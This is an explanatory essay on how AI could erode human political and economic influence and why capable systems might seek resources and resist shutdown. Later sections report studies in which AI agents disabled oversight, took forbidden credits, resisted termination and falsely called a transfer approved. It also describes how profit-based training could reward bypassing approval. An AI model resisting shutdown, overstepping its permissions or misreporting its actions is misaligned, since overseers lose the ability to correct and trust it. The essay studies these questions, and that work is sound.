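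Most of these writers expect people to be comfortable. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander jokes that the worst outcome under a few super-rich owners would be having only a moon to yourself, because some of them have promised to give away part of their wealth. But people would depend on the owners to keep that promise, and the owners might not effectively control their AI systems.

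Governments could change any of these outcomes by taxing capital. Scott Alexander considers this fairly likely, because voters who tolerate billionaires while the economy needs them may be less generous once billionaires are immortal and no longer work. Millidge also expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power. Trammell and Patel warn that owners could avoid such a tax by building their next robot factory in another country, which would be easy once factories needed no local workers. If capital earned 100% a year, an investor with equal amounts in two countries could have twice as much in the lower-tax one within a year by putting all new investment there. They conclude that the tax would have to be nearly worldwide.

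## Would governments still answer to people whose labour they no longer need?

If the parcel company's AI system stopped paying dividends, the shareholders could sue. A Delaware judge would order the company to pay, and if it refused, officers could seize its vans and its bank account. A share has value because judges and officers will do this for its owner. Taxes on capital and laws against AI ownership also depend on judges and officers to enforce them.

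Governments currently need the people whose property they protect. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that society serves human interests partly because it relies on human labour and thinking. If AI supplied both, governments could still protect people but would have fewer reasons to.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

A government needs people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters, and each role gives them some power over it. Workers can strike, taxpayers can demand a say in return for their money, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI workers could do the jobs, their owners could pay the taxes, and drones could replace the soldiers, though people would still have their votes.

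David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that democracy came from competition between countries rather than from moral enlightenment. In his account, countries that educated their people and gave them a say in government gained stronger armed forces and richer economies than their rivals.

AI could weaken that incentive by lowering the wages a government can tax. As a rough example, suppose a government spends $200,000 on a child's education, and she then works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years and pays 30% of her wages in tax. At $40 an hour, she pays $960,000 in tax. At $3.75 an hour, the wage under competition with AI workers in the earlier payback example, she pays $90,000. The government may still pay for her education because parents vote or because ministers care about children, but it would lose $110,000 by doing so.

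Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to spread. In the economy, AI replaces workers and takes over business decisions. In politics, AI comes to run much of the state, which works efficiently but gives citizens little part in governing. In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch, and some of it may exploit their weaknesses. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. If a movement had persuaded everyone to stop farming, its members would have starved, but such a movement could keep spreading once machines did the farming.

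These changes could reinforce one another, even if nobody seizes power and the AI system doesn't want any. Suppose Delaware comes to collect most of its revenue from AI-run companies. The parcel company asks the state to drop a rule that a person must approve each new route, and mentions that it could move to Nevada. The state can't afford to lose the tax, so it agrees. The company's profits rise, and the state depends on it even more. Most residents learn about the change from an AI-written summary that describes it as a cut in red tape. Few object, and the next year the company asks for something else.

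People's loss of influence could be relative or absolute. Suppose voters effectively direct $500 billion of a $1 trillion economy. Years later, they direct $1 trillion of a $20 trillion economy. They can do twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 50% to 5%, which is a relative loss. If they later direct only $100 billion, they can do less than when they started, which is an absolute loss. A relative loss can turn into an absolute one if whoever directs the other 95% outbids people for land and electricity. To describe an extreme absolute loss, Jedlička quotes Kulveit and colleagues, who compare people's lives to those of "cattle in an industrial farm".

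One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that these pressures were more likely to concentrate power in a few people, or in misaligned AI systems, than to disempower humanity as a whole. The difference might be small for most people. Even so, voters who want their influence back would need to know whether to restrain a few owners or the AI systems those owners think they control.

### What oil states can tell us

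The "intelligence curse" is the idea that a government living on income from AI would neglect its people, as some governments living on oil income do. It is named after the resource curse, the claim that natural wealth tends to harm a country. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, observed that a government with large oil revenues can grow without taxing its citizens. It then depends on them less, and has more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, says "no representation without taxation" is how later scholars condensed this argument.

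In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), the political scientist Michael Ross reviewed a literature of hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil and gas make authoritarian governments last longer. An analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy.

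From 1960 to 1979, authoritarian states with oil were as likely to become democracies as those without it. After 1979, the states without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes the change to the nationalisation of oil industries in most oil-rich developing countries during the 1970s, which gave rulers control of profits that had gone to foreign companies. If he is right, AI income would be most dangerous to democracy where rulers controlled it directly, as they could under some forms of public ownership.

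The quality of a government might also affect how much oil its country produces, but Ross thinks this would hide the curse instead of creating it, because companies avoid exploring in undemocratic and violent countries. An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district gives some support to Mahdavy's explanation. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment didn't.

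Some studies in Ross's review find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies and harms poor ones. Within countries, oil and similar windfalls tend to keep elected local officials in office longer. Brazilian municipalities that received larger windfalls from the central government also had more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor.

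Smith and Waldner, who are more sceptical, argue that any political resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The small states there survived for particular historical reasons, and when Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse. They note that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite being major oil producers, and suggest that oil may sometimes have helped new democracies last. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* similarly reports that oil-rich Latin American countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

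Even the studies that find a curse mostly show dictatorships lasting longer. They give little reason to expect an established democracy to collapse because it finds a new source of income. The intelligence curse is therefore a more serious worry for people who already live under authoritarian governments when the AI income arrives.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the danger greater or smaller. An oil state still needs engineers, officials and soldiers. The Shah of Iran lost power in 1979 despite enormous oil revenues, and Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that he had no alliance with any independent social class. A ruler with AI workers and drones might need no such alliance, so the oil evidence could understate the danger. But oil sits in the ground until someone pumps it, whereas the owner of an AI system has to keep improving it as rivals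 build better and cheaper ones. If competition passed most of the gains on to customers, a ruler would have less easy money to live on.

### Why Norway avoided the curse

Norway has vast oil income and remains a stable democracy. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) attributes this partly to what the country already had when oil production began in the early 1970s: a long democratic tradition, an effective civil service and a strong labour movement. Many groups had enough political power to stop a small elite from taking the money.

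Voting also affected how Norway spent its windfall. Suppose three citizens earn 20, 30 and 100, and the government has a windfall of 15. If it pays for public services that benefit everyone equally, each citizen gains 5. If it cuts taxes in proportion to income, they gain 2, 3 and 10, so two of the three prefer the services. Mehlum and colleagues make this argument for Norway, where most voters earn less than the average. If a few people owned most of the AI in an economy, an even larger majority would earn less than the average. Voters should then strongly favour sharing the income from AI, but this would affect policy only if their votes still decided it.

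Norway taxes oil companies at a marginal rate of 78%, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, and puts the state's petroleum income into a fund. The fund held $2.2 trillion by May 2026, as Thorsson (2026) reported in *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026*. That is nearly $400,000 for each resident.

But Norway still needed its people's labour. Mehlum and colleagues found that the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, mainly because far more women took jobs. Public childcare made this easier, and the growing welfare state employed many people.

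The government also still depends on their taxes. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* puts total government spending in 2025 at 2,692 billion kroner, or 61% of the mainland economy (which excludes oil and gas). Non-petroleum taxes came to just over 40% of the mainland economy, or roughly 1,800 billion kroner. The state's net income from petroleum that year was about 664 billion, according to the Norwegian government's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026). Norway therefore collected more than two and a half times as much from ordinary taxes as from oil and gas.

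Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can share out a windfall fairly. But its government still needs citizens to work and pay tax, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive without that need.

### Pensioners, voters and people who don't work

Rich countries already support many people whose work the economy doesn't need. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people. They see no law of nature that would stop this from continuing indefinitely.

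The support could also become cheap. If an economy grew twentyfold and its population stayed the same, paying everyone today's average income would take only 5% of its output. Many governments already spend a larger share on pensions.

Trammell and Ho explain why rich citizens keep paying taxes. If one of them cheats, the others' taxes pay for the courts that force him to comply. The others keep paying because the same would happen to any of them who cheated.

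Refusing to trade with anyone who stops paying works against one cheat, but it may fail if the payers all change their minds together. Suppose 100 people own all the robots, and each gives $10 billion a year to the rest of the population. If one owner stopped, the other 99 would refuse to trade with her, which would cost her $30 billion a year, so she keeps paying. But if all 100 agree to stop on the same day, each saves $10 billion a year and nobody punishes them. Trammell and Ho discuss a purely charitable arrangement of this kind and warn that a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end it. They know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

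Such a bargain is harder in a democracy, because the owners would need a majority in parliament. Today they would also face many people with a personal stake in the transfers. Workers who pay for pensions expect to draw one later, many have parents who would otherwise need their help, and any of them could become disabled. If nearly all income came from capital, the people paying would have less reason to expect to need the support themselves. Existing transfers show that people can receive help without being productive, but most of the people who pay for that help, and the officials who deliver it, still work.

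The right to vote doesn't depend on how much a person produces. A retired driver's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and no democracy would need to change its constitution for the surgeon to keep voting after AI took over the job. Voters could keep formal control of the state for as long as elections continued.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, expects that AI could let a small elite ignore elections, laws and the threat of strikes while all of them continued on paper, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with her. Today, a defeated president who refused to leave office would need soldiers, tax collectors and police officers to keep obeying him, and enough workers to keep the economy running. Any of these groups could stop him by refusing. If AI systems did all their work, whether he stayed in power would depend on whose orders the systems followed.

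Military AI could make governments either more or less accountable to their people. An army of machines that obeyed only lawful orders might resist a coup more reliably than human soldiers, who can be loyal to a general. But the same army would be very dangerous if the president, or a developer, could secretly change which orders it obeyed. Voters would need some way to check the machines before a crisis, since they couldn't count on a mutiny during one.

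Voters also have only limited control now. A majority that wants a particular data centre to close usually can't close it, because the law protects its owner and the political process is slow. Critics of the idea of gradual disempowerment can fairly say that powerful companies and distant governments are nothing new. But if people's labour were no longer needed, they could no longer apply pressure by withholding it when voting failed.

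### Would people let it happen?

*Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe harms that each tend to make the others worse. Jedlička thinks these gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. People resist by forming unions and parties, striking, rioting, and voting for new laws, and some of this could slow or reverse the process.

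He expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, which might soften the shock, while China's Communist Party has tight control over how companies use AI. People would also disagree within each country. Those who earned their living from AI, or had grown attached to an AI companion, might defend AI against those who had lost their jobs.

Resistance could even start before the technology arrives. If enough people expect AI to take over, they may force governments to restrict it first. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail.

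Jedlička's historical examples show clearly that workers resisted, but less clearly that they succeeded. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He says the direct effects of this resistance were often short-lived. Workers did better later in the century. Trammell and Ho suggest this may be because industry needed skilled people and brought them together in cities, where they could organise large strikes if the government denied them the vote. Hollywood's writers likewise went on strike for rules on AI in 2023, while the studios still needed them.

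People would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when they still did much of the work but the danger might not yet look serious. If they waited until AI could do nearly everything, a general strike would cause little disruption. Jedlička notes that today's threatened workers include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were, but this advantage would last only until AI could do their jobs.

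Jedlička admits that nobody can predict how such conflicts would end. A government might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help security forces suppress revolts. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His critique is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or the same everywhere, but it doesn't show that people would win.

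### What happens when countries compete

Duvenaud argues that rivalry between countries once rewarded governments for educating and empowering their people. If AI could produce goods and fight wars, he reasons, the same rivalry would reward governments for building data centres instead.

It could also put cautious countries at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. Country A lets AI workers do everything and grows by 30% a year. The table shows how far ahead Country A would be after ten years, depending on what Country B does. The growth rates are illustrative.

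| Country B's policy | B's yearly growth | Size of A's economy compared with B's after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Bans AI workers | 3% | 10.3 times |
| Keeps them out of many industries | 15% | 3.4 times |
| Requires human review of important decisions | 25% | 1.5 times |
| Requires cheap automated checks | 29% | 1.1 times |

Opponents of strict rules argue that a country in B's position would lose control over AI as well as income. The fastest growth might move to places with few rules and no monitoring of AI, and it could be hard to bring back once factories, suppliers and skilled teams had gathered there. B's laws would still protect its citizens at home, but they would apply to a shrinking share of the world economy. These opponents conclude that large democracies keep more control over AI by hosting it under tolerable rules than by driving it abroad.

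The table supports this argument much more strongly against a ban than against oversight. A country that gave up five percentage points of growth for human review would still have about 40% of the two countries' combined output after a decade. That loss might be reasonable, although a government that feared a war might refuse to accept it.

People can also lose control of their government even if their country wins the race. If A's government dropped human review to stay ahead of B, its citizens would be safer from B but have less say in how they are governed. Governments often treat their own power as if it were their people's, and during a rivalry they can justify this by accusing anyone who asks for a slower pace of helping the enemy.

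Rivalry does give governments one strong reason to keep AI under control. No general wants weapons that might ignore an order to stop, or that an enemy could turn against him. A government would also suffer more from a disaster than the parcel company would, because its own army and cities would be hit. But this is a reason to keep AI obedient to the government, and a dictator would have the same reason. It also gives a government little reason to prevent harm to other countries, whose citizens can't vote it out.

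## Why would a superhuman system seek resources and autonomy?

Active loss of control, unlike the passive kind, requires a system that works against the people in charge of it. Hardly anyone would ask for such a system, but people might get one anyway. The usual explanation is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to pursue instrumental goals, such as money, computing power and freedom from interference.

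### A chess robot that resists shutdown

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave an early version of this argument. Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess and win. Even if the robot doesn't fear death or dislike people, it has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them, because more computers would improve its play.

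The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Under his instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents would probably pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because those goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. These instrumental goals include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent system would care about people.

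Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading. He points out that people with very different aims file tax returns because it saves them trouble, not because they have a drive to file them.

Suppose the parcel company's AI system aims to deliver as many parcels as possible. The directors decide to retrain it to maximise profit, which would mean abandoning the villages that lose money. Fewer parcels would then arrive, so the system has a reason to resist retraining. But if the directors wanted to replace it with a newer system that had the same goal and delivered 10% more, it would have a reason to favour the replacement. Bostrom similarly suggests that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, and more reason to preserve its goal. The directors would therefore meet the most resistance when they were trying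 to correct a goal they had got wrong.

An AI with a modest goal might still seek more resources. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, since it can never be completely certain of the number. He adds that this continues only if the agent has nothing better to do and using extra resources has no downside for it. If two counts had reduced the chance of a mistake to one in a million, even a tiny downside would make a third count not worth doing.

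### What the system would have to be like

The argument makes several assumptions about the system:

- Its goal concerns the future. A program that cares only about its next move has no use for money next year.
- It plans well enough to see how money or a disabled off switch would help.
- It judges actions by their results, and has no strong objection to methods such as theft.
- It can get the resources for less than they are worth to it.

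Omohundro expects advanced systems to become more like this because inconsistent systems lose money. If the parcel company's system preferred van A to van B, B to C, and C to A, a dealer could charge it $100 for each swap and collect $300 each time it returned to its original van. Rivals would exploit the weakness until the firm fixed it or failed. Bostrom is less sure that such pressure would remove every inconsistency, since an agent that never meets such a dealer, or refuses its deals, loses very little.

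Some assumptions may also fail for a highly capable system. Bostrom notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get them or faces equally powerful competitors. Omohundro defines his drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so a developer could try to give the chess robot a strong aversion to breaking into computers. The dispute is largely about how reliably training can instill such an aversion.

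### Four outcomes, one of them shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of the argument mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a value. They study optimal policies, the rules of behaviour that earn the most reward. They define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average if its reward function were picked at random.

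For example, the parcel company's system can accept shutdown, which is permanent, or stay on, go through a planning stage and then choose one of three other permanent outcomes: serving cities, serving villages or running warehouses. If each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to be the best, so in three cases out of four the system must stay on to reach the best one.

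The average value of one random outcome is 1/2, and the average value of the best of *n* is

*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

The planning stage has a power of 3/4 because it keeps three outcomes open, compared with 1/2 for shutdown. If the planning stage kept 99 outcomes open, staying on would be best 99% of the time.

The result doesn't depend on drawing the values evenly between 0 and 1. Take any four different values, such as 9, 5, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the 9 in only six of them. In the other 18, the system does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they prove that most reward functions make it best to keep options open. They apply the result to Pac-Man, where one turn leads to a ghost and the end of the game, while the others lead to thousands of lasting outcomes. Most ways of scoring the outcomes make it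 best to avoid the ghost, even if they are unrelated to the game's real score.

How much the system values later states matters a great deal. If it valued only the next state, it would compare shutdown with the planning stage, and each would be better half the time.

Gaining power can also be a waste of time. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is the best move for only a third of random goals. A master key could produce the same numbers for a robot that wants to reach one of three rooms, two of them unlocked, if fetching the key takes a few minutes. The key lets the robot reach all three rooms, but it wants the locked one only a third of the time. Otherwise, fetching the key just delays it.

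Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained AI systems are rarely optimal at complicated tasks and usually see only part of their surroundings. They still expect the main conclusions to apply to such systems. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

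The larger gap is that developers don't pick reward functions at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If a developer succeeded in giving shutdown on request a value of 10, and everything else at most 9, the system would accept shutdown. The theorem shows that such goals are a minority of all possible goals, but not how often training would produce one.

### When power is worth the risk

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to keep what is right in the argument without relying on so specific a model. He considers an agent that picks whichever option has the best results on average, judged by goals we know nothing about. In his sense, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything a second does and more, the agent is more likely than not to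 choose the first. If the first is better in every direction, as it might be with a lot of extra money, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

Real choices are rarely that simple, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. In a version of Tarsney's proof with four possible outcomes, for example, an agent can have either a veto or a campaign. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The campaign raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

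| What the agent wants | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one wonderful outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants the veto and the second wants the campaign. Neither option simply gives more power, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem. He concludes that the claim that agents tend to seek power has some truth but may be of limited use for predicting what they do.

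Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If an agent can bring about any outcome it likes, it no longer has to choose between a veto and a campaign. Suppose a system's prospects are worth 0.6 to it under human direction, 1 if it takes complete control, and 0 if it tries and fails. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%. At a 5% chance, an attempt would be worthwhile only for a system whose present prospects were worth less than 0.05. Tarsney thinks we may learn fairly little from the argument about a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope to rule everything.

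This exception matters because superhuman AI is the kind of system most likely to have such a chance. Tarsney says that even a 50% probability that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't defend the rest of the case for catastrophe, and he thinks it is unclear whether aligning AI will be hard. An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. In one of his examples, friends order a pizza together, and each has complete power over the toppings because the others would happily go along. Once they want different toppings and won't give way, one person's power limits another's.

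### Wanting money and robbing a bank

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the usual arguments fall well short of justifying the fear of catastrophe. He argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it takes a further argument to show that the agent would pursue power, and a much stronger one to show that it would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

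The informal argument for the largest claim is that developers will probably build misaligned systems by accident. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. The examples of training gone wrong are more striking, but still minor. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had to open chests with keys and learned to collect keys instead. Thorstad argues that these were simple systems, and that modern language models understand instructions far better. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why.

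That answer is good evidence that the model knew what people would want, but weaker evidence of what a system would do over months of work if breaking a rule would help it succeed. A dishonest accountant can also explain why fraud is wrong. Experiments in which AI agents can gain something by misbehaving are a better test.

Thorstad also argues that the theorem suggests, at most, that a system would avoid shutdown, which isn't the same as trying to rule the world. He objects to predicting behaviour by counting outcomes, too. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which the system does things like count sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and staying at work offers three, the best outcome for a random goal lies in Dreamland 97% of the time. Either developers could make AI safe absurdly easily, by giving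 it a Dreamland, or a sensible system would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same. Thorstad prefers the second answer, but if he's right, we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state either.

His last objection is that a real agent doesn't rearrange its values. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If someone added blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. He would still be no more likely to commit one, because that depends on how he came to have his values.

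I don't know of a good reply to this that relies on the counting argument alone. People who fear power-seeking need a reason to think that training pushes systems towards it, and the most obvious reason is commercial.

### Training an agent to make money

A firm that wants an agent to make money will reward it for making money. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) observes that people may explicitly train models to acquire resources if this makes them better at valuable work.

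The parcel company might train its system in a simulated business and score it on total profit. Two versions of the system each start with $1 million and earn 2% a month on the money in the business. One version pays out its earnings every month, and the other reinvests them.

| Length of the simulation | Profit if it pays out its earnings | Profit if it reinvests them |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $240,000 | about $268,000 |
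| Ten years | $2.4 million | about $9.8 million |

Training would favour the version that accumulates resources, much more strongly over a ten-year horizon than a one-year horizon. Firms that want AI to take over long-term planning therefore have a reason to reward patience, which is what makes resources useful in the theorem.

The shareholders want the system to accumulate money for them, as a pension fund's manager does for pensioners. This becomes a problem if the training score counts money that only the system can use the same as money that the directors can withdraw. If the simulated directors sometimes withdrew cash at a bad moment, a version of the system that had tied up $5 million in contracts they couldn't cancel would make more profit. Training would then reward it for keeping money out of their reach, although nobody had intended that.

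Profit can reward autonomy in the same way. Suppose each deal the system makes earns $1,000 in profit, and it loses a tenth of its deals if it waits for approval. Asking then costs $100 a deal on average, so a score based only on profit favours a system that doesn't ask. The company could deduct a penalty from the score for each unapproved deal it catches. If it caught only 5% of unapproved deals, the penalty would have to exceed $2,000 for asking to score better, because 5% of $2,000 is $100.

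In a simulation, the company can record everything and catch every unapproved deal, so it should be able to teach the system a clear rule like "ask first". Scoring whether the system follows a rule like "don't become difficult to replace" would be much harder. The system could always ask first and still arrange the business so that nobody else could run it.

The commercial route answers part of Thorstad's objection, since it explains why real training might favour acquisition over other goals. But it doesn't establish his strongest claim. A system can learn to raise profits within the law, as most managers do, and if Grace's earlier argument is right, buyers would pay less for one that went to extremes. We don't yet know how far the habit would extend once a system could take much more.

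### Could an AI system control its own helpers?

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips might choose not to seek power, because it would face the same control problem that people do.

He starts from what economists call a jungle economy, a model by Piccione and Rubinstein. In a market, people get things by exchange, but in the jungle anyone can take everything that a weaker person has. Gans gives each person a strength between 0 and 1. A newly built AI system has a strength of 0 and can spend resources to become stronger. If it reaches strength *y*, its gain is

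*R*(*y*) − *c*(*y*)

where *R*(*y*) is everything owned by people weaker than *y*, and *c*(*y*) is the cost of becoming that strong. It keeps going as long as the next person's property is worth more than the extra strength needed to take it.

If people together own 100 units, spread evenly, then *R*(*y*) = 100*y*. With a cost of 40*y*², the system does best at full strength, where it takes all 100 units and has 60 left after costs. If the cost is 100*y*², it stops at half strength, takes 50 units and has 25 left. So even in the jungle, the cost of gaining power can protect some people. The model also rules out alliances, an assumption that favours the AI because real people can combine against a stronger opponent.

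Gans then changes how the AI becomes strong. He assumes that it can improve only by creating other AI systems with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip system and would want resources for its own purposes, so it would begin by taking the paperclip system's. A superintelligent paperclip system would foresee this and never switch the specialist on. It could still create research systems, which have no power to take anything. Gans concludes that it would get its resources only through voluntary trade, and that people couldn't be worse off. (I think the second part goes too far. A system that only traded could still outbid people for land and electricity.)

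Gans doubts that the paperclip system could build a loyal specialist, one that would hand over what it took. The specialist's work would be done once it handed everything over, but it could never be sure that nobody would need it again, so it would have a reason to stay on and keep gathering power. This is Bostrom's worry about people and AI, applied to two AI systems.

The restraint depends on how likely betrayal is. Suppose the paperclip system would get 10 units by trading or 60 with a loyal specialist, but would lose everything to a disloyal one. On average, it would gain by switching the specialist on if the chance of loyalty were above one in six. People are building more capable AI without having solved the control problem, partly because they expect large gains and have rivals who won't wait. An AI system with rivals of its own might make the same choice.

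Gans recognises that if an AI system can improve itself directly while keeping its original goal, it needs no specialist, and the danger returns. The system might also avoid his control problem by making exact copies of itself, because the problem arises only between agents with different interests.

Thompson rejects the restraint argument by assuming a system strong enough to control any agents it creates. He presents this as a harder case to consider and doesn't argue that it is the likely one. (His own optimism rests on what such a system would gain by leaving people productive.) The assumption has some support, since superhuman AI would be better than the best people at research on control, and Anthropic's agents have already outdone two human researchers on one small problem of that kind. But a superhuman system's helpers would also be harder to control than anything people have supervised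 so far, so its greater ability doesn't show that it could control them.

Gans's argument also doesn't rule out that people will deliberately build a power-seeking system. In a later article for general readers, Gans says the greater risk is that someone builds an AI with the goal of acquiring power and it succeeds. An army or an aggressive investment firm might build the power-seeking specialist that his paperclip system would not switch on.

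## Do current AI systems seek resources or autonomy?

Researchers can partly check the argument about instrumental goals by giving existing AI agents a chance to take resources or resist shutdown. Much of the early work was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic trainers collected striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted their animals. In one AI experiment the paper discusses, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some then disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that some models can disable oversight when given such an instruction, but not whether they tend to do so otherwise.

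Two studies from 2026 tried to measure the tendency.

### Taking another team's credits

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office jobs, done on a computer with realistic files, rules and tools. In one job, the model's team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The model can scale down the team's services and request an extension. It could also take credits from another team, which the rules forbid without approval from the finance department. In other jobs, the model could disable the controls that will end a training run, or keep a machine running past its shutdown date. The instructions never suggest these shortcuts.

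Each model did every job three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 runs in total. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in about 17% of their runs, and the other eight models in 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8%.

The rates below follow from the differences that the study reports between versions, each of which had 210 runs.

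| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules allow the shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Agents rarely took a permitted shortcut that didn't help, so they seem to have taken the others partly because those were useful. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. About 18 of the 86 cases weren't disobedience, because they come from the two versions that allowed the shortcut. Without those versions, the rate is 5.4%.

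A program inspected the computer to decide whether an agent had taken the shortcut, for example by checking whether credits had moved. It sensibly ignored the agent's own account, since Gemini 3 Flash once described a transfer as "finance-approved" when nobody had approved it. The jump to 17.6% also shows that the test detects more shortcuts when agents have more reason to take them. Three AI models then helped audit the 86 cases the program had flagged, and the audit supported 83. Because it covered only flagged cases, the audit could find false alarms but not shortcuts the program had missed.

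In 74 of the 83 cases, the agent tried the official route first. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did what it could within the rules but was still 500 credits short, so it took the missing credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was carrying out a coherent plan against its users.

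### An administrator that refuses to stop

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models the job of administering a Linux computer. Each model worked through a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The researchers counted a model as seeking power if it gathered resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required.

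An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them. The researchers then corrected the rates for the judge's mistakes:

true rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the share of tasks the judge flagged, *q*₀ is the share of harmless tasks it correctly passed, and *q*₁ is the share of real cases it caught. With *p* = 1.82%, *q*₀ = 99.6% and *q*₁ = 100%, the true rate is about 1.4%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five between 0.28% and 1.54%. Even Gemini's figure may be too high, because the model often saw the names of later tasks, guessed what they required and started on them, which looks more like confusion than seeking resources or autonomy.

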